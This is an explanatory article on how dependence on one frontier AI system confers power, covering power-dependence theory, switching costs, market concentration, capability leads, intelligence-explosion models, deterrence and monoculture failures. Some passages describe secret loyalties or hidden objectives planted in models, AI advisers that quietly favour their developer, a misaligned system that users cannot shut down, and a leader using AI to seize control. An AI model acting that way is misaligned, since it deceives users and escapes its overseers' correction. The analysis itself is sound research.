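# Dependence on a Single AI System and the Concentration of Power

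## What is dependence on a single AI system, and when does it give someone power?

Single-system dependence means that an organisation or society cannot carry out important functions without one particular AI system and could not replace it quickly. These systems are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and sell access to them over the internet. Firms use them to write software, officials to draft and summarise documents, armies to sort intelligence, and individuals to get advice. Anyone who can steer, withhold or break such a system may gain power over those who rely on it. Governments faced this issue twice in 2026, when a US export order led to the worldwide withdrawal of two Anthropic models and when the Pentagon fell into a dispute with Anthropic, its only supplier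 of AI for classified work.

In the middle of the twentieth century, a sociologist and an economist worked out how one party's dependence on another gives the other power. Most of what they wrote also applies to AI, but applying it requires first defining the "single system".

### What counts as one system

Someone who types a question into an AI product relies on a model, the company that provides it, and the hardware that runs it. The model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters, which the developer set through training. Servers run many copies of this file at the same time. Because the copies share the same strengths and hidden flaws, consulting ten thousand of them is, for most purposes, like consulting one adviser. A company serves the copies to customers, sets the terms of use and decides when a new version replaces the old. That company depends in turn on data centres,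 which often belong to a separate cloud provider, and on the specialised chips inside them.

Two products can differ at the top of this stack and share the same lower layers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) therefore analyzes the whole network of chips, cloud contracts, interfaces and data, since several models may depend on one cloud provider or one chip supplier. Conversely, a company that has contracts with several clouds may still depend on a single model supplier. During the 2026 export episode, companies that had bought the affected models through major cloud platforms lost access at the same moment, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), because the legal duty fell on the model's supplier and not on the platforms.

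Open-weight models remove only one of these dependencies. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so others can run the models without permission. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that running them at scale still requires Nvidia's chips, TSMC's factories and the large cloud companies.

What counts as a single system depends on the event in question. For a flaw in the model, it is the model and all its copies. For a commercial or legal cut-off, it is everything the company supplies, and for a chip embargo or data-centre failure, it is everything that relies on the same chips or data centre. Another system is an alternative only if it would still be available after the same event.

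### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relation rather than to a person or group, so calling X powerful is empty unless one says over whom. The source of power is the weaker side's need. In his account, A's dependence on B rises with how much A cares about goals that B can help or hinder, and falls with how easily A can reach those goals elsewhere. An alternative that would take a year to adopt therefore does little to reduce dependence.

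Emerson defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A (Pab = Dba). Likewise, B's power over A equals A's dependence on B (Pba = Dab). A's power advantage is Pab minus Pba. He left open how stakes and alternatives combine to determine dependence, which he considered an empirical question, so the equations show whether power rises or falls but not by how much.

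The pair of equations also covers a supplier's dependence on its customers. Emerson gives the example of two children, A and B, who are each other's only playmates. When a third child moves in and befriends A but not B, A needs B less and slowly comes to dominate their games, though B has not changed. Likewise, a supplier that wins new customers needs its old ones less, and they lose influence over it even though they have done nothing.

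Power in this sense can also exist without being used. It becomes visible only when the stronger side demands something the weaker side would rather refuse, so years of smooth service are poor evidence that a supplier lacks power.

Emerson described four ways a weaker party can change the balance of power. It can want the thing less, find other sources, make itself more valuable to the stronger side, or join with others in the same position so that the stronger side has nowhere else to turn. The weaker party can also revise its own values until the demands no longer hurt, which Emerson called cost reduction, but this leaves it exposed to the next demand. A ministry that rewrites its own rules to match its AI supplier's terms of use makes those terms easier to accept but remains just as dependent on the supplier.

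The economist Albert Hirschman had reached a similar idea about states in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). The book received almost no attention at first, as the economist Barry Eichengreen recounted in 2026, but it later became a foundation of what people now call geoeconomics. Its central idea is the "influence effect", in which a dominant state can shape its trade so that an interruption hurts its partners more than itself. Suppose trade worth 10 units makes up 1% of a large country's commerce and half of a small country's. If that trade stops, both countries lose 10 units, but only the small country has a crisis.

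Hirschman adds that dependence can be created deliberately. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, summarises his argument that a large state first steers commerce toward smaller partners and then exploits the dependence it has created. Companies can do the same without political aims. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) draws on economic work from the 1980s and 1990s that found an "invest then harvest" pattern in markets where leaving is expensive, in which suppliers offer customers good terms and then profit from them once they are stuck.

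### What a cut-off costs

Suppose a user gets 100 units of value a day from an AI system, after subtracting its price, and the supplier cuts the user off for 180 days. If a substitute worth 90 units a day is ready after 7 days, the user loses 100 units a day for those 7 days and 10 units a day for the remaining 173, a total of 2,430 units. If no substitute is ready within the 180 days, the user loses 18,000 units.

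For a wait of *t* days the loss is 100*t* + 10(180 − *t*), or 1,800 + 90*t*.

| Substitute (worth 90 a day) ready after | User's loss over 180 days |
|---|---|
| 0 days | 1,800 |
| 7 days | 2,430 |
| 30 days | 4,500 |
| 90 days | 9,900 |
| not within 180 days | 18,000 |

A user who cares only about these units would concede anything up to the loss to avoid being cut off, so the loss is the most a supplier can extract by threatening a cut-off. The difference between the two cases, 15,570 units, is the extra leverage the supplier has when the user lacks a substitute. This calculation doesn't depend on market share. A company with 5% of the market could extract up to 18,000 units from a hospital that built its records system around one model, while a company with 80% could extract at most 2,430 from a customer that keeps a tested second system.

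Market share does affect how easily the supplier can bear a cut-off. Say the supplier earns 20 units a day from this user, so that it loses 3,600 units over a 180-day cut-off. If the user has a fallback, the supplier would lose more than the user, so the threat is not very believable. If the user has no fallback, the user would lose five times as much as the supplier. A supplier with thousands of customers would hardly notice the loss of 3,600 units, but one with only two customers might not survive it.

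The length of the wait in practice depends on switching cost, which is the money, time and lost performance involved in moving from one system to another. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists several contributors to this cost, including accumulated chat history and the set-up of specialised tools with their credentials and access policies. Customers who have built a product around one model may also have to retrain staff and rework core parts of the application, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025). For private users, the assistant's memory adds to the switching cost. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) describes users who would have to teach a new system their preferences and give up years of tailored context, some of it intimate.

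Others think these switching costs are modest. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) treats AI providers as more interchangeable than makers of packaged software, since several offer comparable capabilities and a firm's own code stays portable. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) acknowledges that routing software, which sends each request to any of several models, may make switching easier still. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites an estimate that moving usage to open models would be worth some $25 billion a year, but still regards the barriers as surmountable when the price gap is large enough. Each view is probably right about some users. A firm that uses a model to sort customer emails can change supplier within days, but an army that has cleared only one vendor for its secure network can't.

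### Withholding, steering and exclusive use

The calculation above covers one use of leverage, withholding the system. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) notes that a supplier can also narrow, reprice or delay access without cutting it off completely, and that the mere possibility of this changes the bargaining when an institution has built its work around one family of models. The supplier can also restore access selectively, to its friends first. But everyone sees when a supplier withholds access, and doing so costs it revenue and gives every other customer a reason to look for a fallback.

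Steering means changing what the system produces while the service continues. A supplier can build refusals and content limits into a model, or release an update that changes its recommendations and the kinds of errors it makes. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (not the LessWrong post of the same title), describes AI advisers whose advice subtly favours the company that built them, either by design or because nobody checked what the training had rewarded. Having many substitutes protects users much less against steering, because a user who doesn't notice the bias has no reason to switch, even with ten alternatives readily available. People are exposed to steering when they trust the output, and the figures of 2,430 and 18,000 do not measure that trust.

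The holder can also keep the best capabilities for itself. 80,000 Hours observes that AI companies already deploy some models internally without releasing them. The people affected may never have used the system. For example, a government is vulnerable if a rival state can use a superior model to break into its networks, even if that government has never signed an AI contract. The LessWrong post distinguishes "power-to", the ability to produce an effect, from "power-over", the ability to make someone do what they do not want to do. Exclusive use begins as power-to. It depends on the size and duration of the lead over other systems, and has little to do with switching costs. Emerson's scheme can be stretched to cover this case, since the government now depends on its rival's restraint.

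### Who can hold the leverage

The developer is the obvious candidate to hold this power, since it trains the model and sets the terms. But a state can give the developer orders, so a foreign customer depends on both, even if it signed a contract only with the developer. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes how continuity of service in countries without frontier developers depends on the commercial decisions of foreign firms and the regulatory decisions of foreign governments.

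A few insiders can also hold control. An executive or engineer with access to training might plant a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in the system to serve a particular person or group. Researchers have trained models with hidden objectives, though 80,000 Hours describes the examples so far as very basic and easy to detect. An outside attacker might also take control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes this danger as greatest for automated armies, because a successful cyber-attack would let the attacker command the army, not just disable it.

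The last possible holder of power is the system itself. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) counts AI as a centre of power alongside the state, enterprises and people, and finds its influence most obvious at present in what people take to be true and how they interpret it. Many readers will doubt that AI belongs on this list, but dependence can make a system hard to switch off whether or not it has aims of its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the legal authority and the physical means to switch a system off and still be unable to do so, because it has no workable way to operate without it. In the earlier example, a user with no substitute loses 18,000 units whether the supplier cuts the service or the user does. If the system turns out to be misaligned, pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend, the user would have to accept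 that loss to stop it.

These holders compete with one another, and a safeguard against one can help another. 80,000 Hours gives the example of stronger government oversight of AI companies, which makes it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

### Concentration, dependence and abuse

Public debate often fails to distinguish between concentrated supply, dependence and abuse. Supply is concentrated when few companies in a market sell a product. *Artificial Intelligence* measured concentration across the layers of the AI supply chain on one index and found that it increases upstream from the models. Dependence concerns a particular user's situation. According to *The Inference Bottleneck*, many business customers depend on one provider in a market that has several, because their data, architecture and tools tie them to it. Even in a market with one seller, buyers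 may not be dependent if they could return to their old methods within a week. Abuse concerns conduct, and evidence of concentrated supply or dependence does not establish it.

Concentration and dependence reinforce each other. Concentration leaves customers with fewer alternatives, and dependence weakens the penalty for bad conduct, because a customer who finds a fault but cannot readily leave has little leverage to make the supplier fix it. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* builds its model of AI oversight on this point. *Artificial Intelligence* cites the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that a firm that dominates its market can afford political influence and has good reason to seek it, so economic and political concentration strengthen each other.

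### When concentration becomes extreme

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) gives the clearest current definition of the extreme case. In it, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire enough economic, political, military or ideological power to severely disempower a majority of people, and this becomes entrenched as "a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". Acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment must all be present. Other papers have begun to cite the definition, including *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how readily language models help users who seek to shift power.

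Under this definition, dependence can lead to disempowerment, since an actor that controls indispensable AI infrastructure can dictate terms to the governments and industries that need it. Stead and Hobbs also list technological dependency as a form of entrenchment, because a society that can no longer function without a system, or has let the alternatives disappear, cannot easily remove whoever controls it.

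80,000 Hours uses a stricter definition, in which a small number of people make all of the important decisions about the future. It counts only human holders of power, though it concedes that no clear line separates them from AI ones. Even a successful coup in one large country would be only a step towards meeting this definition, since no government today decides everything. The guide also allows that power may stay distributed, because AI capabilities could level off, competition could spread them, or regulators and voters could push back in time. The events of 2026 fall far short of either definition, although Stead and Hobbs call the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War "a warning shot". A supplier with an 18,000-unit hold on one hospital has real power over that hospital. To come close to the definition, it would need a comparable hold on most of a population, and those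 people would need to have lost the means to build a substitute.

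## How likely is one AI system to pull ahead of the rest?

One system could gain that kind of hold on most of a population only if it pulled well ahead of the others in users or in capability. By late 2026 no system had clearly done so. Several companies sold frontier models of similar quality, and the top model on one widely used index usually lost its place within weeks. Economists have a fair amount of evidence on whether rising costs and customer lock-in will reduce the number of competitors. There is far less evidence on whether AI systems that do AI research could turn a short lead into a long one, and this question accounts for most of the disagreement about how likely a single dominant system is.

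### Training costs, chips and cloud companies

A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it, and each answer costs comparatively little to produce. A company with more customers therefore has a lower training cost per customer. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, call this a classic case of economies of scale. They add that one model can do many kinds of work, from copy-editing to health advice, so a developer with a good model can enter new markets cheaply. They cite estimates that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million and that spending on computing for frontier systems roughly tripled every year for 15 years.

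If training costs rise faster than the market, there is room for fewer developers. Suppose a frontier model costs $1 billion a year to develop and customers together pay $12 billion a year above running costs, enough to cover the costs of twelve developers. If development costs triple every year and customer payments above running costs double, then after three years a model costs $27 billion a year and those payments total $96 billion, enough for three developers. If both triple, there is still room for twelve. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster.

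The first draft of Korinek and Vipra's paper, from September 2023, described a market in which GPT-4 had a clear technical lead and OpenAI had most of the sales. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, and xAI, which Elon Musk had founded only in March 2023, ranked third. This is evidence against an early victory for one company. But Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits, so we can't infer much from a crowded early market about how many firms will remain.

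Developers also need computing power, and the markets that supply it are more concentrated than the market for models. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that in 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that train and run most models, and the three largest cloud companies had 74% of the cloud market. Even a well-funded newcomer may have to rent its chips from a company that sells a competing model.

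The cloud companies have also invested in the developers. Microsoft backed OpenAI, while Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group critical of the large technology companies, argued in 2025 that the key players had hardly changed in two years despite talk of disruption. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft was building models to compete with OpenAI's and, as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could have deprived it of computing power. These ties do not clearly favour a single winner, though. Google builds its own Gemini models and also backs Anthropic, so a cloud company can profit from keeping more than one developer in business.

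Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, say that by May 2026 the field of leading model builders had narrowed to three: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They worry most about the startups that build applications on these models, because a model builder can launch a rival application and then charge the startup more or give it slower service. That would be an abuse of power over the startup, but it could happen with three model builders as easily as with one.

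Data from users might push the market further towards concentration. In the usual account, more users generate more data, which improve the model and attract still more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models this loop with η/μ_D, the ratio of how strongly use feeds back into quality to how fast data lose their value. Above a critical value of this ratio, the market tends towards natural monopoly even if nobody behaves anticompetitively. The paper predicts that the industry will cross that value as developers rely more on human feedback and on data that models generate themselves. Korinek and Vipra are more doubtful. They write that user data are not the main source of improvement in these models, and they cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a lagging firm can even benefit if each extra batch of data adds much less than the one before. The record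 of the leading models so far fits Gans's result better.

### Personal agents

An agent is an AI product that acts for its user, for example by booking a table or paying a bill. Max von Thun argued in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* in November 2026 that agents could provide the lasting advantage that models no longer give. He heads the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. He writes that models are becoming interchangeable for most tasks, but that an agent is harder to leave because it remembers its user's preferences and works through their bank, calendar, email and social media accounts.

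Another reason to expect people to settle on one agent is that two agents with authority over the same bank account and calendar may pay a bill twice or book two trips for the same week. Chatbots don't have this problem, since someone can put the same question to two of them and compare the answers. If people do settle on one agent, a better model would no longer be enough to win a customer.

Large technology companies start with an advantage. Von Thun writes that Google bundles Gemini with its search engine and Android, Meta bundles its Muse agent with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft bundles Copilot with Office. He adds that such companies restrict rivals' access to the same platforms. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) had similarly predicted in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that agents controlled by platform companies would deepen surveillance and entrench incumbents. *Integrating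 AI Assistants and Agents*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), warns regulators against applying the framework they built for Big Tech to AI, since AI may upset the position of the companies that framework was meant to restrain.

So far the case for lock-in rests on how agents work and what happened with earlier platforms, not on measurements of how many people try to switch and give up. Von Thun himself describes the market for agents as still competitive. Bundling may also entrench several companies' agents instead of one. An office worker could come to depend on Microsoft's agent at work and Google's on their phone.

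### How often the lead changes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 topped this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI reports that 17 models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, led the index from then through June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

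The count overstates the turnover among companies, because a company's new model often replaces its own earlier one at the top. OpenAI held five of the six longest leads since March 2023. It stayed on top for 194 days in a row as o1 replaced o1-mini, and in 2025 its o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro again led in succession. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader, and acknowledges that some leads would last longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

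Even so, the margins were small. In Epoch's data to June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. A customer who lost access to one could have switched to the other with very little loss of raw capability. The index is less informative about models that companies use only internally, so a developer could be well ahead without its published scores showing it.

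Open-weight models limit how long any lead can last, because anyone with enough chips can run them. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, according to Epoch AI. The four-month figure is rough. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to another Epoch AI analysis, and at that rate it takes about seven months to rise 8 points, rather than four. The frontier rises in jumps, so the lag in months depends a good deal on which models one compares.

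The newest estimate, from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), is of the same order. It measures how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, it put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. On some narrower tests, the gap has disappeared. *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, a financial trade article from PYMNTS, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of financial research.

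In cybersecurity, where a lead could give one state a direct advantage over another, the gap is wider. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The lead between countries has also been more stable than the turnover among models suggests. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14. Users who can wait longer need little equipment. Epoch AI found in its review of 2025 that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

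The OECD brief estimates that the quality-adjusted price of using language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of developers with a model that was the best available at its price rose from two to eight over about three years. But agents use far more text per task than chatbots do, so a firm's total bill can rise even as the price per unit falls. Low prices could also drive smaller developers out of the market later, because they make it harder for those developers to recover what they spent on training.

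In recent years, the company with the best model has held its lead for a few weeks or months before a competitor matched it. The argument that one system will pull far ahead depends on a lead of that length becoming much more valuable.

### How AI research could widen a lead

Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop". A lab with better models than its competitors can use them to write code and do research, so it builds its next model sooner. Its lead keeps growing unless further progress becomes harder too quickly. In the extreme case this becomes an intelligence explosion, the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 term for the rapid acceleration that follows once machines can improve machines.

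*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, explains why the acceleration might be large. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. The computing used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year. Each year, better algorithms also cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third, and improvements made after the main training run provide perhaps another threefold gain. Together, these increase the effective computing behind the best models more than 30-fold a year. While AI does only a small part of research, this growth hardly affects total research effort. Once AI systems contribute as much as human researchers, the total begins to grow at closer to the AI rate. The figures are uncertain, and the one for improvements after the main training run rests on an informal estimate by Anthropic.

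A simple calculation shows how this could affect a lead. If capability doubles every four months, a company four months ahead has twice the capability of its nearest rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead gives the company 16 times its rival's capability. Now suppose that progress speeds up from the first rate to the second when a company fully automates its research, and that both companies stop improving at 256 times the capability at which they reach full automation.

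| Months after the leader automates | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.7 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 8 | 256 | 16 | 16 |
| 12 | 256 | 256 | 1 |

The follower is never more than four months behind, but for a while it has only a sixteenth of the leader's capability. It catches up after the leader runs out of improvements, unless the leader has used those months to stop it.

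Forethought has built models to estimate whether research would speed up like this. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider a world in which AI does all AI research and only software improves, while the stock of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which improves the software again. Whether this loop speeds up depends largely on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last. If it is below 1, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas outweighs the extra research, and progress slows.

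For example, suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes four months. With *r* = 2, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so the next two take 2.8 months and then 2. With *r* = 0.5, each takes twice as long as the one before, so the next two take 8 months and then 16. Eth and Davidson judge that *r* could well be above 1, but the evidence comes from past research by humans in a few areas of AI and is also consistent with a value below 1.

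A second Forethought paper, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025) by Davidson and Houlden, adds two unknowns: how much full automation speeds up research at the start, and how far software can improve before it reaches physical limits. They guess there is about a 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. These odds assume that AI already does all of the research. If people still have to do some essential step, progress can go only as fast as that step allows. Experiments could also slow progress, because even a million copies of an AI researcher would need chips to test their ideas, and the paper's model holds the number of chips constant.

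AI certainly helps to build AI, but it is not clear that such a loop has begun. Korinek and Vipra cited Google's announcement in 2024 that AI produced more than a quarter of its new code, though a share of code is a poor measure of how much faster the next model arrives. Epoch AI's index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Epoch AI connects the change with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its attempts. An explosion would make the frontier curve upwards, but it has followed a straight line since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

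This is reasonable evidence that no explosion was visible in released models by the time of Epoch's 2026 analysis, but it doesn't show whether one is coming. A point on the index doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of research output. AI may also be doing more and more of the work while the remaining problems get harder, in which case the trend would stay straight until one effect outpaced the other.

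### When a lead becomes decisive

A leader 16 times ahead may still be unable to dominate anyone. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. A company or state with that advantage might choose not to use it, but using it could create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world in which one agency makes decisions at the highest level and no rival can challenge it.

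Bostrom argued that the likelihood of such a lead depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is compared with the gap between competitors. If AI went from roughly human level to far beyond it within days, the leading project would probably finish before the next one began. If that took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. He thought either outcome was possible for anything between a few months and a few years. The gaps that Epoch and Raschka measured, from three months to a little over a year, fall in this middle range, as do the durations that Forethought considers.

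If the factor of 16 refers to effective computing, it equals about ten months of progress at growth of 30-fold a year. The United States has at times led China in AI by more than that, and it did not come close to dominating China as a result. But those leads were in chatbots and coding assistants, and ten months could matter far more if the leading system can break into military networks or design new weapons. A partial parallel is the period from 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and did not use them to prevent the Soviet Union from building its own.

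A rival could also steal the leading model. Because a model is a file, the thief would have the leader's capability as of the day of the theft, without paying to train it. Theft therefore does a lot to keep rivals close to the leader when progress is slow, but less when it is fast. If capability doubles every month and the thief cannot improve the stolen model, the leader's model will be 16 times as capable after four months. To keep up, the thief would need chips and a similar research operation, or would have to keep stealing newer models.

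Physical constraints would also slow the leader down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts fast progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where researchers can rely on reasoning and simulation, and slower progress in drug development or high-energy physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. Military dominance also depends on physical work. A system might quickly design a better missile defence, but somebody would still have to mine the metals, build the factories and test the interceptors. Cyberattacks and persuasion need much less equipment, so a leader in a hurry would probably use those. The leader might also use its system to take over a state that already has an army.

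### Threats to sabotage a leader

Rivals that expect to lose the race have a reason to interfere with it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seems close to a decisive advantage, its rivals fear that it will either dominate them or lose control of its AI, and both outcomes threaten their survival. They can spoil a training run with covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, physically attack data centres. A state that knows this should hesitate to bid for dominance. The paper argues that this already describes relations between the major powers, and recommends that states make the threat clearer and keep data centres away from cities.

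The theory has some plausible foundations. Large data centres are hard to hide, and they need power stations, cooling equipment and a steady supply of chips, all of which an attacker can disrupt. A rival state also doesn't need a comparable AI system to make the threat, so it could do so even if it were a year behind.

The weakness of deterring an AI leader by threatening its data centres is that rivals might not know when to attack. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is unmistakable. A software-driven intelligence explosion could take place inside existing data centres, with no new construction for satellites to photograph. A rival might have to judge from stolen documents whether a training run was an ordinary product update or an attempt to gain a decisive lead. If AI capability doubles every month, a government that takes four months to decide will face an opponent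 whose AI is 16 times as capable as it was at the start. The leader can also store copies of the model in many places, so destroying one data centre may only cause a delay.

A government that takes the threat seriously might equally strike too early, against a rival that had no such plan. An attack on a data centre would cut off everyone who relied on the models running there, including hospitals and ministries in countries that had no part in the dispute.

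## What happens when a model that everyone uses fails or errs?

A faulty update to a widely used AI model, or a flaw it has had since training, can affect as many people at once as an attack on a data centre. Computer scientists compare this danger to a farming monoculture, in which one disease can destroy every field because all the farmers planted the same crop. In a model monoculture, many organisations use the same model, or models with the same flaws, so they make the same mistakes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the market for language models that businesses build into their own software.

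### Ten banks

Suppose ten banks each use an AI system to check payments, and each system has a 2% chance of failing in a given year. On average, 0.2 systems fail per year, whether or not the banks use the same model. If all ten share one model, and only the model can fail, there is a 2% chance that all ten systems fail together in a given year. If their failures are independent, that chance is 0.02 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 100 quadrillion.

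The shared model makes a year without any failures more likely. The chance that at least one bank has a failure in a given year is 2% with the shared model and 18% with independent systems. Each bank's manager faces a 2% risk in both cases, and so has little reason to ask what the other banks use. A central bank does have a reason, because customers can pay through another bank if theirs stops, but not if all ten stop.

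Making the systems partly independent still leaves a substantial risk that they all fail together. If half of each bank's risk comes from a flaw that all the systems share, the probability that all ten banks fail together is about 1%. If the shared flaw accounts for only a tenth of the risk, the probability is still about 0.2%. Multiplying the ten banks' individual probabilities of failure gives a figure that is far too low unless the systems have almost nothing in common.

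*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes such common-mode failures from failures that spread from one service to others that depend on it. The outage in Amazon's northern Virginia cloud region on 20 October 2025 involved both. Snapchat, Venmo and Lloyds Bank all had trouble that day because they relied on that region. Amazon repaired the original fault, in the address records of one database, in about three hours. But other Amazon services depended on that database, and full recovery took about 15 hours. Using ten different AI models would protect the banks against a flaw in one model, but a bank that could not pay its debts could still cause the banks it owes to fail.

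### How a more accurate model can make everyone worse off

In the bank example, the shared model does no harm until it fails. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm under normal conditions, even if it is more accurate than what it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than the evaluators, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the evaluators err independently. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

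In a simplified version, two firms take turns hiring one of three candidates. One candidate is excellent and worth 10 to either firm, and the other two are worth 5 each. A ranking puts the excellent candidate either first or, by mistake, last. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the candidate correctly 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, the excellent candidate is hired 80% of the time. If both use their own evaluators, the second firm can still hire the excellent candidate when the first firm doesn't, so the candidate gets a job 84% of the time (1 − 0.4²).

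| Average value of the firm's hire | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 7.8 | 7.0 |

Each firm is better off with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and get 7.0 each, when they could have had 7.1. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

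They prove that for any level of human accuracy, some more accurate algorithm has this effect if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking must be better on average than its runner-up. The firm that hires second then benefits from using an independent ranking. Second, that firm must do better when its competitor chooses less accurately, since a less accurate competitor leaves better candidates behind.

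The loss in the example is small, and it disappears if the algorithm is right more than 84% of the time. Raghavan himself has since argued, with Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), that the harm is limited. They cite a later result that the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one firms reach when they choose freely, and the difference is usually much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models.

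Hedden and Raghavan also point out that one algorithm could combine many independent assessments. In their simulations, firms that shared such a combined ranking hired better people than firms that used their own rankings. But someone has to produce the separate assessments, and firms often buy an algorithm to avoid that expense.

### The same people rejected everywhere

An average error rate can hide who bears the errors. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured how often several systems all fail the same person, divided by the rate expected by chance. If two lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants, chance alone would lead both to refuse the same 1%. If both refuse the same 3%, the measure is 3.

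Researchers trained models to make predictions about German borrowers and people in US census surveys. In one version of the experiment, the models for different tasks learned from the same people's records, and in the other they learned from separate samples. The models that shared training data generally failed the same individuals more often, but their accuracy was almost identical, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. The effect was weaker for racial groups than for individuals, so a check for racial bias could miss it too.

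Sharing a whole model had less consistent effects. In tests on photographs of faces, Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models built on CLIP, a large image model. They had predicted the opposite. They suspect that CLIP's much broader training data kept the models built on it from learning quirks of the small set of photographs.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture shuts more people out of work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one, however the firms rank them. A shared ranking helps the successful candidates, since those who get one offer tend to get several and can choose among them. Checking one algorithm for discrimination is also easier than tracing how dozens interact.

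This is a good reply where the number of places is fixed, as it roughly is in hiring and college admissions, but many decisions have no such limit. If every bank uses the same fraud detector and it wrongly flags a customer, the customer may lose access to all of them without opening a place for anyone else.

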